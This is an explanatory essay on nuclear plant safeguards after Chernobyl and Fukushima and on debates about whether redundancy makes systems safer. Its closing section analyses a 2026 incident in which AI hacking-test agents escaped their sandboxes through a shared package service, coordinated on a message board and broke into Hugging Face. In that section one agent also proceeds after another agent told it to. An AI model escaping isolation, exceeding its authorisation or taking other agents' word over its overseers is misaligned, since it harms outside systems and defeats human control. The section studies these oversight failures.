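Japan replaced NISA in 2012 with a regulator outside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The new regulator's 2013 rules applied to existing plants as well as new ones, which closed the legal gap that the IAEA had blamed for some of NISA's inaction. At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, TEPCO built a seawall, fitted watertight doors and put air-cooled gas-turbine generators on high ground. France added a diesel generator for each reactor, each in its own reinforced building.

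At Daiichi, the switchboards that carried power from generators 2B and 4B flooded. A new generator on a hill adds little if its power also has to pass through a switchboard that can flood. To keep a backup working in a flood, engineers have to protect the whole route from the fuel tank to the pump, including cables and controls.

The IAEA's safety group suggested in 2012 that plants should first recheck their assumptions about external hazards, then improve their power supplies, cooling water, instruments and protection against hydrogen, and finally add extra mobile equipment. The group also warned that so many improvements could distract operators and regulators from meeting existing safety requirements.

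### Pumps and generators for the worst case

Since 2012 the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has required plants to prepare for losing all alternating-current power and normal access to cooling water for an indefinite period. Under the industry's programme, called FLEX, staff first use whatever still works, such as batteries and steam-driven pumps, and switch off less important equipment to make the batteries last. They then connect portable pumps and generators stored at the plant. Two national depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, are supposed to deliver further equipment within 24 hours.

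Plants also installed connection points in advance, usually with an alternative in a different place. Workers at Daiichi had no such points for their power trucks. A single fire engine can pump enough water to replace what a large reactor boils away a day after shutdown. It is harder to lower the reactor's pressure, find a water source and connect the hose before the fuel melts.

France has a similar programme, with a national team of about 300 specialists who train to reach any plant in the country and support its staff within 24 hours. Crews from elsewhere are less likely to be injured, exhausted or searching for their families. However, they need passable roads or working helicopters. The plant's own staff have to manage until they arrive, and Unit 1 at Daiichi could not have waited 24 hours.

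The value of portable equipment therefore depends on whether people can reach it. In the earlier example, three generators with a shared weakness all failed together about once in 2,000 attempts. Suppose a portable generator fails once in ten attempts. If it fails independently of the others, the chance of losing all power falls to one in 20,000. But if the flood that disables the three generators also keeps the crew from connecting the portable one half the time, the portable generator fails in 55% of those cases, and the chance of losing all power is about one in 3,600. These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that clearing a road or moving a storage shed could matter more than buying a second portable generator.

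US regulators disagreed about how well plants should protect this equipment. After Fukushima, the NRC asked plants to recalculate their flood and earthquake hazards, and some of the new estimates exceeded the original design basis. In 2019 the commissioners made FLEX a permanent rule, but voted three to two against a general requirement to protect the equipment against the new estimates. The majority preferred to decide plant by plant. The dissenters thought this could leave equipment meant for extreme floods protected only against the old design flood. Their objection seems strong, since floods above the design basis are one of the main reasons plants bought the equipment.

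#### Filtered vents and hydrogen recombiners

A filtered vent passes gas from a reactor's containment through water, gravel or metal fibres, which trap most of the radioactive particles, including caesium. Noble gases such as xenon get through because they hardly react with anything, but they disperse without contaminating the ground. Sweden installed filtered vents on its reactors in the 1980s, and France and Germany also had them before Fukushima. In 2012 the European Commission counted 32 reactors without them. Japan's new rules required them for boiling water reactors like those at Daiichi.

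In the United States, the NRC's staff recommended filters in 2012 for 31 boiling water reactors with containments similar to Daiichi's. The staff estimated that the filters would cost more than the benefits it could express in money, but argued that defence in depth still justified them. The commissioners instead ordered vents that could work during a severe accident without normal power, and in 2015 they abandoned the plan to require filters. Supporters of that decision argued that such accidents were very unlikely, and that adding water to the containment would trap much of the radioactivity anyway.

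The disagreement was partly about whether to count only cancers or also the cost of abandoning contaminated towns. The calculated number of cancers can be small even when that cost is large, and both estimates depend on how likely the accident is. A filter also doesn't help if the valves won't open, which was the problem at Daiichi. The American vents should at least be easier to open, while a country that added filters but kept the old valves would still have had vents that were hard to open.

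Many plants have also installed passive hydrogen recombiners. These contain metal plates coated with platinum or palladium, on which hydrogen combines with oxygen to form water:

2H₂ + O₂ → 2H₂O

Passive hydrogen recombiners need no electricity and start by themselves, so a blackout does not disable them. But they can't remove hydrogen as quickly as the fastest releases produce it, and they can become hot enough to ignite it. They also have to be installed where the hydrogen goes, which at Daiichi was outside the containments.

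FLEX pumps, modern filtered vents and French rescue teams have not yet been used in a core meltdown. Drills can show that a crew can connect a pump in time, but not how the crew would manage with high radiation and false instrument readings. The longest recent test of backup power was at the Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine, which lost its grid supply for a month from 23 September 2025 and ran on diesel generators. Its six reactors had been shut down for about three years, so they needed far less cooling than a reactor that has just shut down.

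#### The American proposals of 2026

In July 2026 the NRC proposed a broad revision of its reactor rules, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. It would define a "beyond design basis event" and set numerical thresholds for sorting events, so that safety assessments concentrate on "credible, realistic risks". The agency estimated that the changes would save it and the industry a total of $1.86 billion, before discounting.

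Thresholds based on data could help regulators avoid spending heavily on negligible risks, but they are less reliable for rare floods. The 2011 tsunami would not have looked credible based on TEPCO's short earthquake record. The draft would also let plants make some changes without prior approval if the calculated increase in accident risk is very small and defence in depth remains. Such a calculation covers only the hazards analysts include, and Japan's early risk studies left out floods.

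A second proposal, in September, would relax earthquake design requirements where the risk is lower and change how the NRC imposes new requirements on existing plants (gHale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026). Neither proposal lists the FLEX rule among its main changes. But the second September change could affect the response to a future accident, because FLEX was a new requirement for existing plants.

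### The emergency building at Fukushima Daiichi

One of the most useful precautions at Daiichi was an emergency centre that TEPCO built after an earthquake at another of its plants, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, in July 2007. That earthquake started a transformer fire that burned for about two hours. It also jammed the door of the emergency response room, so the staff had to organise their response outside. TEPCO then built new emergency centres at its plants, on bearings that reduce shaking. The one at Daiichi stood on high ground and had its own generator and filtered ventilation. It opened in July 2010, eight months before the tsunami.

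Hundreds of people worked in Fukushima Daiichi's earthquake-resistant emergency building during the accident. Without it, the superintendent would have had to direct work on several failing reactors from an ordinary office building damaged by the earthquake, or move his staff off the site as radiation rose. TEPCO had also stationed fire engines at Daiichi because of the 2007 fire at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant. Though intended for fighting fires, they became the main means of pumping water into the reactors.

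The emergency building kept the people inside safe from the flood and partly shielded them from radiation, but it did not give them accurate information, and for hours they wrongly believed that Unit 1's condenser was working. TEPCO had learned valuable lessons about shaking and fires from the 2007 earthquake, but that earthquake had not tested any of the company's assumptions about tsunamis.

### Pripyat and the hospitals near Fukushima

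Pripyat, a town of about 49,000 people, was 3 kilometres from Chernobyl's Unit 4. On the day of the explosion, a Saturday, officials issued no public warning and children went to school. The evacuation began at 14:00 on 27 April, more than 36 hours after the accident. About 1,200 buses emptied the town in roughly three hours.

Officials had some reasons to delay the evacuation. The first radioactive cloud largely missed the town, and radiation there rose sharply only during the following night. Soviet guidelines made evacuation compulsory only if people might receive 750 millisieverts, and the buses had to come from elsewhere. But none of this justified silence, because officials could have told people on Saturday morning to stay indoors and close their windows. They were also slow to stop people across a much larger area from drinking contaminated milk, which gave many children high thyroid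 doses. Several thousand people exposed as children later developed thyroid cancer, and UN scientists attributed a substantial share of the cases to radiation. A prompt ban on local milk could have prevented many of these cancers without moving anyone.

Japan's government acted much faster. By the evening of 12 March 2011 it had ordered everyone within 20 kilometres of Daiichi to leave. The area included hospitals and care homes, where many people could not walk or needed constant treatment.

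Futaba Hospital was about 4.5 kilometres from the plant. On 12 March buses took away 209 patients who could walk and most of the staff. About 130 patients and the 98 residents of an associated care home remained, with very few people to look after them. On 14 March buses collected the care-home residents and 34 of the patients. They travelled to a school gymnasium, a journey of more than 200 kilometres that took about ten hours, without proper medical care. Some died on the way and others soon afterwards. NAIIC, the parliamentary commission, counted at least 60 deaths by the end of March among patients and residents of hospitals and care homes near the plant, about 40 of them from Futaba and its care home.

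A rough calculation shows how badly this compared with the radiation risk. UN scientists later estimated that evacuation spared adults in the affected towns at most about 50 millisieverts. Radiation protection specialists usually assume about a 5.5% risk of fatal cancer or equivalent harm per sievert:

0.05 × 5.5% ≈ 0.3%

That is about one in 360, mostly decades later, so the risk to an 85-year-old would be much lower. At Futaba and its care home, roughly one person in eleven died within three weeks. Some of them might have died anyway in a region without reliable electricity or supplies, but the difference between the two risks is very large.

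The calculation uses information that officials did not have on 12 March, when they could not rule out a much larger release. An order to stay would also have been dangerous for patients whose nurses had left. A hospital can only shelter its patients if it keeps getting staff, medicine and electricity, and many drivers refused to deliver food and fuel to the area between 20 and 30 kilometres from the plant, where the government told people to shelter indoors.

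Careful preparation seems to have made evacuation less dangerous. Shuhei Nomura and colleagues studied 328 residents of five care homes in Minamisoma, north of the plant, and found that mortality was 2.7 times as high after the accident as before. But mortality varied greatly between homes, and in one it did not rise at all. The numbers for each home were small, but the differences suggest that much of the danger came from how the homes moved and cared for people, not just from how far people travelled.

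Japan's plans now allow patients for whom the journey is more dangerous than staying to wait in buildings with filtered air until suitable transport and care are ready. Most other people within 5 kilometres of a plant would leave before a release, and people between 5 and 30 kilometres away would first shelter indoors. These plans depend on usable roads and intact houses, which a natural disaster can destroy. On 1 January 2024 an earthquake on the Noto peninsula blocked roads and wrecked houses near the Shika plant, which was already shut down. If there had been a release, many residents could neither have left nor sheltered safely. In 2025 Japan's regulator adopted three days as a guide for how long people should initially expect to stay indoors.

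The American proposal of July 2026 would scale emergency planning to each reactor's risk. According to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the NRC wants protective actions to do "more benefit than harm" and would keep the ability to extend a response beyond the planned zone. That principle fits what happened at Futaba Hospital. A smaller zone may suit a small reactor that could release little radioactivity, but it leaves more people without a plan if the release is larger than estimated. Before 2011, Japan's emergency planning zones extended only 8 to 10 kilometres, so when the evacuation area reached 20 kilometres, hospitals in the outer half had to move their patients without a plan.

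## Does adding safeguards make a dangerous system safer?

Most of the changes after Chernobyl and Fukushima Daiichi added safeguards, such as fast shutdown rods, generators on high ground and portable pumps. Researchers have disagreed for decades about how much they help. The dispute began with the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which led the sociologist Charles Perrow to conclude that some kinds of plant will have serious accidents no matter what safeguards their owners add.

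### Perrow and Three Mile Island

Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) describes an accident made up of small faults. On 28 March 1979 a relief valve on the reactor's cooling circuit stuck open, letting water escape. A lamp in the control room indicated that the valve was closed, because it showed only the command the valve had received, not its actual position.

Emergency pumps started automatically and forced water into the circuit. The operators had no gauge for the water level in the core, so they relied on the level in a connected tank, the pressuriser. Boiling in the core was raising that level even though the reactor was losing water. They feared that the tank would fill completely, which could damage the circuit, so they cut the pumps to about half their flow. Much of the core then melted, though Perrow did not know this in 1981.

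Other faults added to the confusion. So many alarms sounded that the operators had to silence some, and the computer's printout ran up to an hour and a half late. A supervisor did not trust a backup system for handling radioactive liquid because it leaked so badly, and the staff vented radioactive gas instead.

Perrow thought that two properties made such accidents unavoidable. One is interactive complexity, where parts of a system can affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators can't quickly understand. The other is tight coupling, where a disturbance spreads before anyone has time to intervene. The steam generators at Three Mile Island could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 minutes for some other designs. In a system with both properties, ordinary faults will sometimes combine into an accident that nobody foresaw. Perrow called this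 a normal accident because it comes from the nature of the system, not because it happens often.

On this view, a new safety device may stop the fault it was built for, but it also adds valves, sensors and connections that can interact with the rest of the system. Perrow wrote that the danger of normal accidents grows with a system's complexity, "including the complexity added by the safety features".

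An obvious objection is that engineers had foreseen this accident. In September 1977, the same type of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency pumps. The reactor was running at only about 9% of capacity, and they found the fault in time. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which built both reactors, wanted to warn other plants, but their memo was still circulating inside the company when the Three Mile Island accident happened.

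Perrow replied that warnings are easy to pick out only in hindsight. American plants sent their regulator about 2,000 reports of safety events a year. The memo had also stalled because some of the company's experts feared that leaving the pumps on would overfill the circuit. After the accident, the company told plants to leave the pumps on. According to Perrow, this advice proved dangerous at another plant within months, and the company partly reversed it.

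This is a good defence of the people involved, but it doesn't show that the accident was unavoidable. A lamp connected to the valve itself would have removed much of the confusion while adding very little complexity.

### How well the theory fits Chernobyl and Fukushima

Perrow's *Normal Accidents* uses Chernobyl as an example of a precaution that helped cause an accident, because the staff were testing a new source of backup power. The test is a weak example, since several other events could have set off the same runaway. The emergency shutdown is a much better one, because xenon, withdrawn rods and graphite displacers combined to make it increase the reactor's power, and the operators had only seconds to react.

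Specialists had known about the defect in Chernobyl's control rods since 1983, and engineers later corrected the worst of it, which suggests that the accident could have been prevented. The plant also lacked an independent shutdown system and a strong containment, so it did not have too many safeguards.

In *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents*, Perrow (2011) accepted that poor regulation and ignored warnings are behind many disasters, but he still called Fukushima an unpredictable, cascading disaster. This is only half right, because the flood that disabled the generators was a simple event with a simple effect, and TEPCO had calculated in 2008 that a wave of about that height was possible.

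Perrow's theory describes how the accident spread between units after the flood better than it explains why the plant lost power. Hydrogen and explosions spread damage from one unit to another, and in one case protected a unit, in ways that nobody had planned for and that staff could barely follow at the time.

### When an extra backup adds danger

The political scientist Scott Sagan narrowed the argument to redundancy. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) asked whether posting more guards after the attacks of 11 September 2001 would make US nuclear sites safer. He warned that an extra component can introduce a fault that disables all the others, that people may make less effort when they know others are doing the same job, and that organisations that feel well protected may take greater risks.

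Aircraft engines illustrate how an extra component can do harm. A second engine protects against the loss of the first, but it is also one more engine that could explode and destroy the aircraft. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, gave a deliberately exaggerated example in which each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. The aircraft can fly on any one engine. With n engines, the chance of losing it is:

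R(n) = 1 − 0.99ⁿ + 0.09ⁿ

The chance that at least one engine explodes is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, and the chance that all of them fail without exploding is 0.09ⁿ.

| Engines | At least one explodes | All fail without exploding | Aircraft lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 9.00% | 10.00% |
| 2 | 1.99% | 0.81% | 2.80% |
| 3 | 2.97% | 0.07% | 3.04% |
| 4 | 3.94% | 0.01% | 3.95% |

Two engines are safest here, and each additional engine makes the aircraft more dangerous. Boeing used a similar analysis, with realistic numbers, when it chose two engines for its 777. This result is worse than the one from the beta-factor calculation for backup generators, where extra copies soon stopped helping but did no harm.

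The two nuclear accidents don't show extra copies of a safeguard causing harm in this way. Another generator in a basement at Fukushima Daiichi would have flooded with the rest, but it would not have made the flood more likely. The safeguards that did harm were the valve logic of Fukushima's Unit 1 condenser and Chernobyl's shutdown rods. Each worked as it should in some conditions and was dangerous in others, a problem an engineer would not find by counting backups.

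The way safeguards fail together also matters, because it determines the remedy. In *Redundancy in Designs* (2006), Yellman, who thought the dangers of redundancy had been exaggerated, distinguished between failures that cascade from one component to the next and failures with a common external cause. The tsunami at Fukushima was a common external cause, and the remedy is to put backups in different places. Chernobyl's failure was a cascade, in which bursting channels jammed the control rods and opened the containment. A spare set of the same rods would have jammed too, so the remedy there is to keep one failure from reaching the next component.

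### Sagan's guards

Sagan's claims about people are harder to test, because they depend on how strongly workers react to having colleagues. In one of his models, a single guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and each additional guard lowers everyone's individual chance by 15 percentage points, so six guards have no chance of stopping it.

In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) showed how much this depends on a detail of the arithmetic. He supposed that each new guard multiplies the others' effectiveness by 0.85. If each guard has a chance e of stopping the attack, and one success is enough, n guards succeed with probability 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. The three versions compare as follows.

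| Guards | Subtract 15 points each time | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn thought the multiplied versions more plausible, since many sites employ large guard forces and nobody running them seems to think that individual effort falls to zero. He also said that larger numbers can help because guards who expect to win are less likely to run away, and because a larger force can require two people to be present for any critical task, which makes it harder for one traitor to act. But he added to Sagan's worries by pointing out that a site that hires in a hurry may check recruits less carefully or overwork the guards it has.

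Bunn's main conclusion was that nobody knew the real shape of the curve, and that mock attacks could help to measure it. This seems right, because Sagan had shown only that adding guards could backfire.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) models Sagan's three claims in a computer simulation. In the model, people notice a gap in security and managers hire more guards to close it. As the force grows, managers become less able to supervise it, and attackers find it easier to place someone inside. In the simulation, security rose at first but fell before reaching the desired level, and managers responded by hiring even more guards.

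The simulation supported two of Sagan's three claims. Faults that affect the whole force made the system backfire, and reduced effort made it inefficient and worsened the effect of those faults. Greater risk-taking did not make the system backfire by itself, but it left the system more exposed to a shared fault. These results partly follow from the model's assumptions. In an earlier version, Ghaffarzadegan assumed that a site's capacity to supervise guards stayed the same however many it hired, and a site that also hired supervisors might do much better. The simulation shows that Sagan's argument is coherent, but it can't show how often real organisations behave this way.

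### Relying on the other safeguard

Sagan's best-known example of greater risk-taking is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in January 1986 after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Two rubber rings sealed the joint, and the cold had stiffened both. In his article, excerpted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, Sagan described how managers at the rocket's manufacturer first wanted to postpone the launch because of the cold but changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second ring.

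Others have explained the decision differently. The official inquiry emphasised pressure to launch, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan thought that engineers following ordinary procedures had gradually come to accept a known fault. All three explanations can be partly true, so it is hard to say how much the second ring contributed to the decision.

Japan's rule on station blackouts is a clearer case of one safeguard weakening another. The Nuclear Safety Commission said it did not require a defence against long blackouts because it was confident in the grid and in quick repairs.

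The Chernobyl operators' trust in the shutdown button also fits Sagan's argument about risk-taking. But the test had long been delayed, which gave them a reason to finish it, and there is no evidence that they would have stopped if they had trusted the button less.

The evidence that people made less effort because others shared the job is weaker still. NISA did not review TEPCO's tsunami estimates, and TEPCO passed the awkward forecast to a committee of civil engineers. Each may have expected another body to deal with the problem, but cost, weak legal powers and fear of public alarm would produce the same behaviour, and the inquiries found more evidence for those.

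### What testing can't show

Even if backups never do any harm, their reliability is hard to verify, according to Downer, who studies how regulators judge complex technology. American regulators require each safety-critical system on an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours of use. One aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to reach a billion hours. No manufacturer can test for that, so engineers multiply the failure rates of separate components, which assumes that the components fail independently. As with a plant's backup generators, they can't confirm that assumption by testing.

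Using different designs for backup systems helps, but only partly. Downer cited experiments in which varied designs were more reliable than identical copies, though less reliable than truly independent systems would have been. Engines of different designs, for example, can still fail together because they fly through the same air. In 1982 a British Airways jumbo jet lost all four of its engines in a cloud of volcanic ash. The industry had considered losing all four so unlikely that pilots had learned to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault.

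Fukushima Daiichi had the same weakness. The flood cut off two of its three air-cooled generators along with the water-cooled ones, but the third saved two reactors. Having both types was therefore worthwhile, even though a calculation that treated their failures as independent would have been badly wrong.

Downer also pointed out that a backup usually needs a device to activate it when required. That device can fail too, and if engineers duplicate it, they need another device to select between the copies. Designers also have to guess how things will fail. In 2005 a Boeing 777 pitched upwards after leaving Perth because a faulty sensor sent a high voltage, when the designers had expected a failed sensor to send no voltage. The designers of Unit 1's condenser made a similar guess when they made its circuits respond to a loss of power as they would to a broken pipe.

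Airliners turn out to be about as safe as regulators predict, and Downer did not conclude that redundancy is useless. He attributed the accuracy of the predictions mostly to long experience, because regulators make new aircraft closely resemble old ones whose safety record they know. An industry with less experience has to rely more on the calculation, and therefore on engineers' judgement that its assumptions hold.

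### Predicted and actual meltdowns

The nuclear industry has enough experience to roughly check the predictions of risk models. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Fukushima* (2011), severe accidents have been much more frequent than the models predicted, partly because the models poorly account for single events that disable several safety systems.

Suppose the predicted rate is one core melt per 100,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. By 2011 the world's power reactors had accumulated roughly 14,500 reactor-years, so the expected number of core melts was:

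14,500 / 100,000 ≈ 0.15

By 2011, five reactors had suffered major core melts: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima Daiichi. That is about 34 times the number predicted. The three at Fukushima shared a cause, so it is fairer to count them as one accident, which makes three accidents in total, still about 21 times the number predicted. If accidents happened at random at the predicted rate, the chance of three or more by 2011 would be about one in 2,200.

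The usual reply is that analysts calculated such rates for particular designs, and often only for faults that begin inside the plant. A figure for an American reactor implied nothing about an RBMK, and a study that left out floods made no prediction about a tsunami. Leaving out each accident in turn shows how much this matters. (The total of reactor-years barely changes without the RBMKs, so the table keeps it the same.)

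| Accidents counted | Number | Chance of at least this many at 1 per 100,000 reactor-years | Chance at 1 per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 3 | 1 in 2,200 | 18% |
| Without Chernobyl | 2 | 1 in 100 | 43% |
| Without Chernobyl and Fukushima | 1 | 1 in 7 | 77% |

If only Three Mile Island counts, the record is compatible with the predicted rate, so the reply successfully defends the original calculations. But it also means that those calculations left out the causes of two of the three accidents, so the public could not learn from them how often reactors would melt down.

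Perrow noted in 1981 that owners prefer to call an accident either a freak event or a single fault they have since fixed. People have described Fukushima as a freak event and Chernobyl as a single fault, since fixed. Each description has some truth in it, but an industry that always excludes accidents from the count for such reasons will never find that its predictions were wrong.

All three accidents together are compatible with a rate of one accident per 10,000 reactor-years, so the figures also don't prove that reactors are as dangerous as a pessimist might think. Three events are too few to show whether the rate has fallen as plants have improved.

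### Organisations that seldom fail

American researchers including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts thought Perrow underestimated what well-run organisations could do. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity grids, which did dangerous work with few disasters, and called them high-reliability organisations. They found that these organisations put safety first, learned from small mishaps and trained people to act on their own in a crisis. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor could stop a landing. The organisations also used a lot of redundancy in equipment and staff.

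This partly answers a dilemma that Perrow raised. According to a *Book Review* of *Normal Accidents*, complex systems need operators who can act independently, while tightly coupled systems need central control, so a plant that is both complex and tightly coupled can't easily meet both needs. The high-reliability researchers replied that some organisations do meet both, by keeping a clear chain of command and letting people lower down act when they have to.

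Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, objected that the high reliability researchers had studied comparatively easy cases. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart so that there is time to correct a mistake, and an aircraft carrier in peacetime can postpone its flights in bad weather. Operators of a reactor that has lost its cooling can't postpone their response. Because air traffic control and peacetime carriers are loosely coupled, their good safety records don't contradict Perrow's argument about tightly coupled systems.

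Independent action can also go wrong in a tightly coupled plant. Unit 1's operators at Fukushima Daiichi had a reasonable motive for closing the condenser's return valve on the first evening, but they did not tell the managers directing the response.

It is also hard to recognise a reliable organisation before it fails. Roberts proposed counting how many times an organisation could have had a catastrophe but did not, and calling it highly reliable if the answer was tens of thousands. TEPCO had run reactors for about 40 years without a meltdown, so it might have passed this test the day before the tsunami. The researchers' description of good habits is more useful, because those habits include learning from warnings, which TEPCO did poorly in its response to the 2008 calculation. Onagawa's builders look much better by that standard, though they were also lucky.

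### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Dulac and his co-authors thought that Perrow was too pessimistic because he had considered only one way of making a system safer, adding redundancy. They agreed that this can backfire. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that the designers had added as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen the links between its parts, and these changes often reduce complexity. Engineers also don't have to foresee every accident, just as a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without knowing what will sink the ship.

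Nancy Leveson, one of the three, had developed a model of accidents called STAMP, which treats safety as a problem of control. Engineers usually picture an accident as a chain of failures instead, and try to break the chain by making parts more reliable or adding backups. In STAMP, a controller, which may be a person, a computer or a regulator, has to keep a process within safe limits. It needs accurate information about the state of the process and a correct understanding of what its actions will do. If either is missing, an accident can happen even when every part works as designed.

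The Mars Polar Lander, an American spacecraft, was lost after its software shut off the engines during the descent. The legs had produced brief signals as they unfolded, and the software took these to mean that the craft had landed. According to Dulac and colleagues, the legs and the software both did what their designers had specified. A second copy of the software would have made the same mistake.

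Chernobyl fits this model closely. The rods began to move into the core as designed, but the order to insert them was unsafe, and the operators had neither the information nor the training to know that. More reliable rods of the same design would not have helped. The most valuable repair was the extra absorbers, which made the reactor itself less prone to a runaway reaction rather than adding a backup.

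Fukushima fits the model less well. False water-level readings and unlit valve lamps misled the people in charge, as the model would suggest, but the generators and switchboards failed because they were flooded. An analyst can still describe the flood as a failure of control by pointing to the regulator, which had no power to order protection and never asked about the tsunami. This flexibility makes the model useful for finding weaknesses in advance, but it also means that hardly any accident could count as evidence against it.

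Removing hazards also has limits. TEPCO could have built the plant on higher ground, but the reactors would still have produced decay heat after every shutdown, so they would have needed cooling and some backup in case that cooling failed.

### What the two accidents can settle

At least one safeguard at each plant made matters worse, so adding a safeguard does not always make a plant safer. The accidents also show that safeguards are not necessarily independent just because they are separate pieces of equipment.

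The evidence favours Perrow's critics on whether these particular accidents were preventable. PreventionWeb's *'Fukushima tragedy could have been avoided'* describes two reports that found the disaster largely preventable, one of which, by the Carnegie Endowment, blamed a regulator that was not independent enough. The flood protection that Daiichi lacked and the later changes to the RBMK's control rods required no new science.

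But another accident can be likely even if every past one was preventable. If 400 reactors each have a one-in-10,000 chance of melting down in a given year, we should expect a meltdown about every 25 years, and after each one investigators may find a cheap precaution that would have prevented it. Perrow's broader prediction that some accident will always get through is therefore unsettled, because two accidents are too few to confirm it and a few more decades without a meltdown would not refute it.

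The accidents also cannot show whether safeguards do more good than harm overall, because investigators study the cases in which safeguards failed. When a generator starts as it should after a grid failure, operators just log it. A few successes are known, such as the generator that saved Units 5 and 6 at Fukushima. At Three Mile Island, a strong containment building kept most of the radioactivity inside even though much of the core had melted. Chernobyl had no such building, but the two accidents were too different for a fair comparison, since a containment might not have survived Chernobyl's explosion. Three Mile Island is still good evidence that an extra layer can work after several others have failed.

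Perrow went on to argue that some systems are too dangerous to exist. That can't be judged from accident records alone, because it also depends on what would replace the electricity, who would bear the risk of each alternative, and how much weight people give to a small chance of losing a region for decades. Dulac and his co-authors called such questions trans-scientific, a term that Alvin Weinberg, a former head of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, used for questions that scientists can inform but can't settle.

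## The OpenAI test that reached Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing how well its AI models could attack computer systems. It had switched off some safeguards to reveal the models' full ability. The isolation around the test failed, and the models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had first noticed models getting past the isolation more than six weeks earlier.

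### The safeguards that were on and off

The models were working as agents, which means they carried out long tasks by themselves, running commands and using software. In their test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to turn the flaw into a working attack. Each agent had its own sandbox, a virtual computer meant to cut it off from the internet and from other agents.

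In a technical report published in August 2026, OpenAI named three protections that its commercial products have and the test lacked: filters that block dangerous hacking requests, standing instructions to stay within the task, and a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but they did not run on these tests, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

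Switching off the filters made sense, because testers can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses every hacking request. That reason doesn't apply to the monitors, since a monitor that only reads and raises an alarm doesn't change the score. OpenAI said it had concentrated its monitoring on internal coding work rather than on research. The test therefore depended on its isolation, backed by a general security tool that looked for unusual network activity.

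The tasks made escape attempts more likely. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these were probably impossible. These unsolved tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another once they found a way to communicate. OpenAI had also trained the main model involved, an internal research model never intended for release, to be very persistent.

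### One service behind the sandboxes

Agents often need to install software packages. OpenAI did not want them to fetch these from the internet, so it gave them access to an internal copy of Artifactory, a JFrog program that stores packages and downloads new ones. But Artifactory itself could reach the internet, and many of the sandboxes used the same login for it.

Artifactory also wasn't designed to hide one user's activity from another, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Agents began using the service to leave notes for one another, and they also found ways to reach the internet through it. OpenAI had relied on Artifactory both to keep agents apart and to keep them offline, so the software's failure removed both protections.

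METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most took no part in the attack.

A simple calculation shows why sharing mattered so much. Suppose 20,000 agents work separately and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

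1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^20,000 ≈ 86%

On average, only two agents would escape. But if all the agents can read a shared message board, the other 19,998 can copy the method. The numbers are invented, and the agents' chances are not really independent, because copies of the same model tend to try the same things. Still, the calculation shows how redundancy, which usually makes a system safer, had the opposite effect here. One working backup generator among several is enough to save a plant, but in this test one success among thousands of attempts was enough to break the isolation.

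The message board also weakened the safeguard provided by the models' training to avoid harmful actions. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. Another agent then told it on the board to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Some agents did refuse to take part.

### The warnings

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who at OpenAI knew | Why it did not lead to a lasting halt |
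|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training runs reached the internet without permission | An internal team | Its significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July compromise |
| 27 June | A security tool reported unusual network activity | On-call responders, who traced it to ExploitGym and the message board | They advised that stopping the run was not required |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory | Responders and the leaders in charge of security incidents | They shut Artifactory down, but treated the problem as one of flaws to repair |
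| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed | The same leaders, as far as OpenAI has said | They had closed the known flaws and did not understand what the message board meant |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Apparently nobody | No monitor was reading the agents' reasoning |
| 19 July | The security tool reported unusual use of credentials | Responders | It did: they began stopping the tests that day |

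The May sighting was the most important, because it showed that the isolation had already failed. OpenAI has not explained what the team did with the information or given a reason for the decision on 27 June. The responders that day knew about the message board, yet eight days later the leaders in charge were unaware of it. The information seems to have been lost twice, the second time within the security response.

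Agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory on 26 June, the day before the alert. If the responders had stopped the run and investigated, they might have found the compromise a day after it began. Instead, the compromise lasted until agents used Artifactory so heavily that it crashed.

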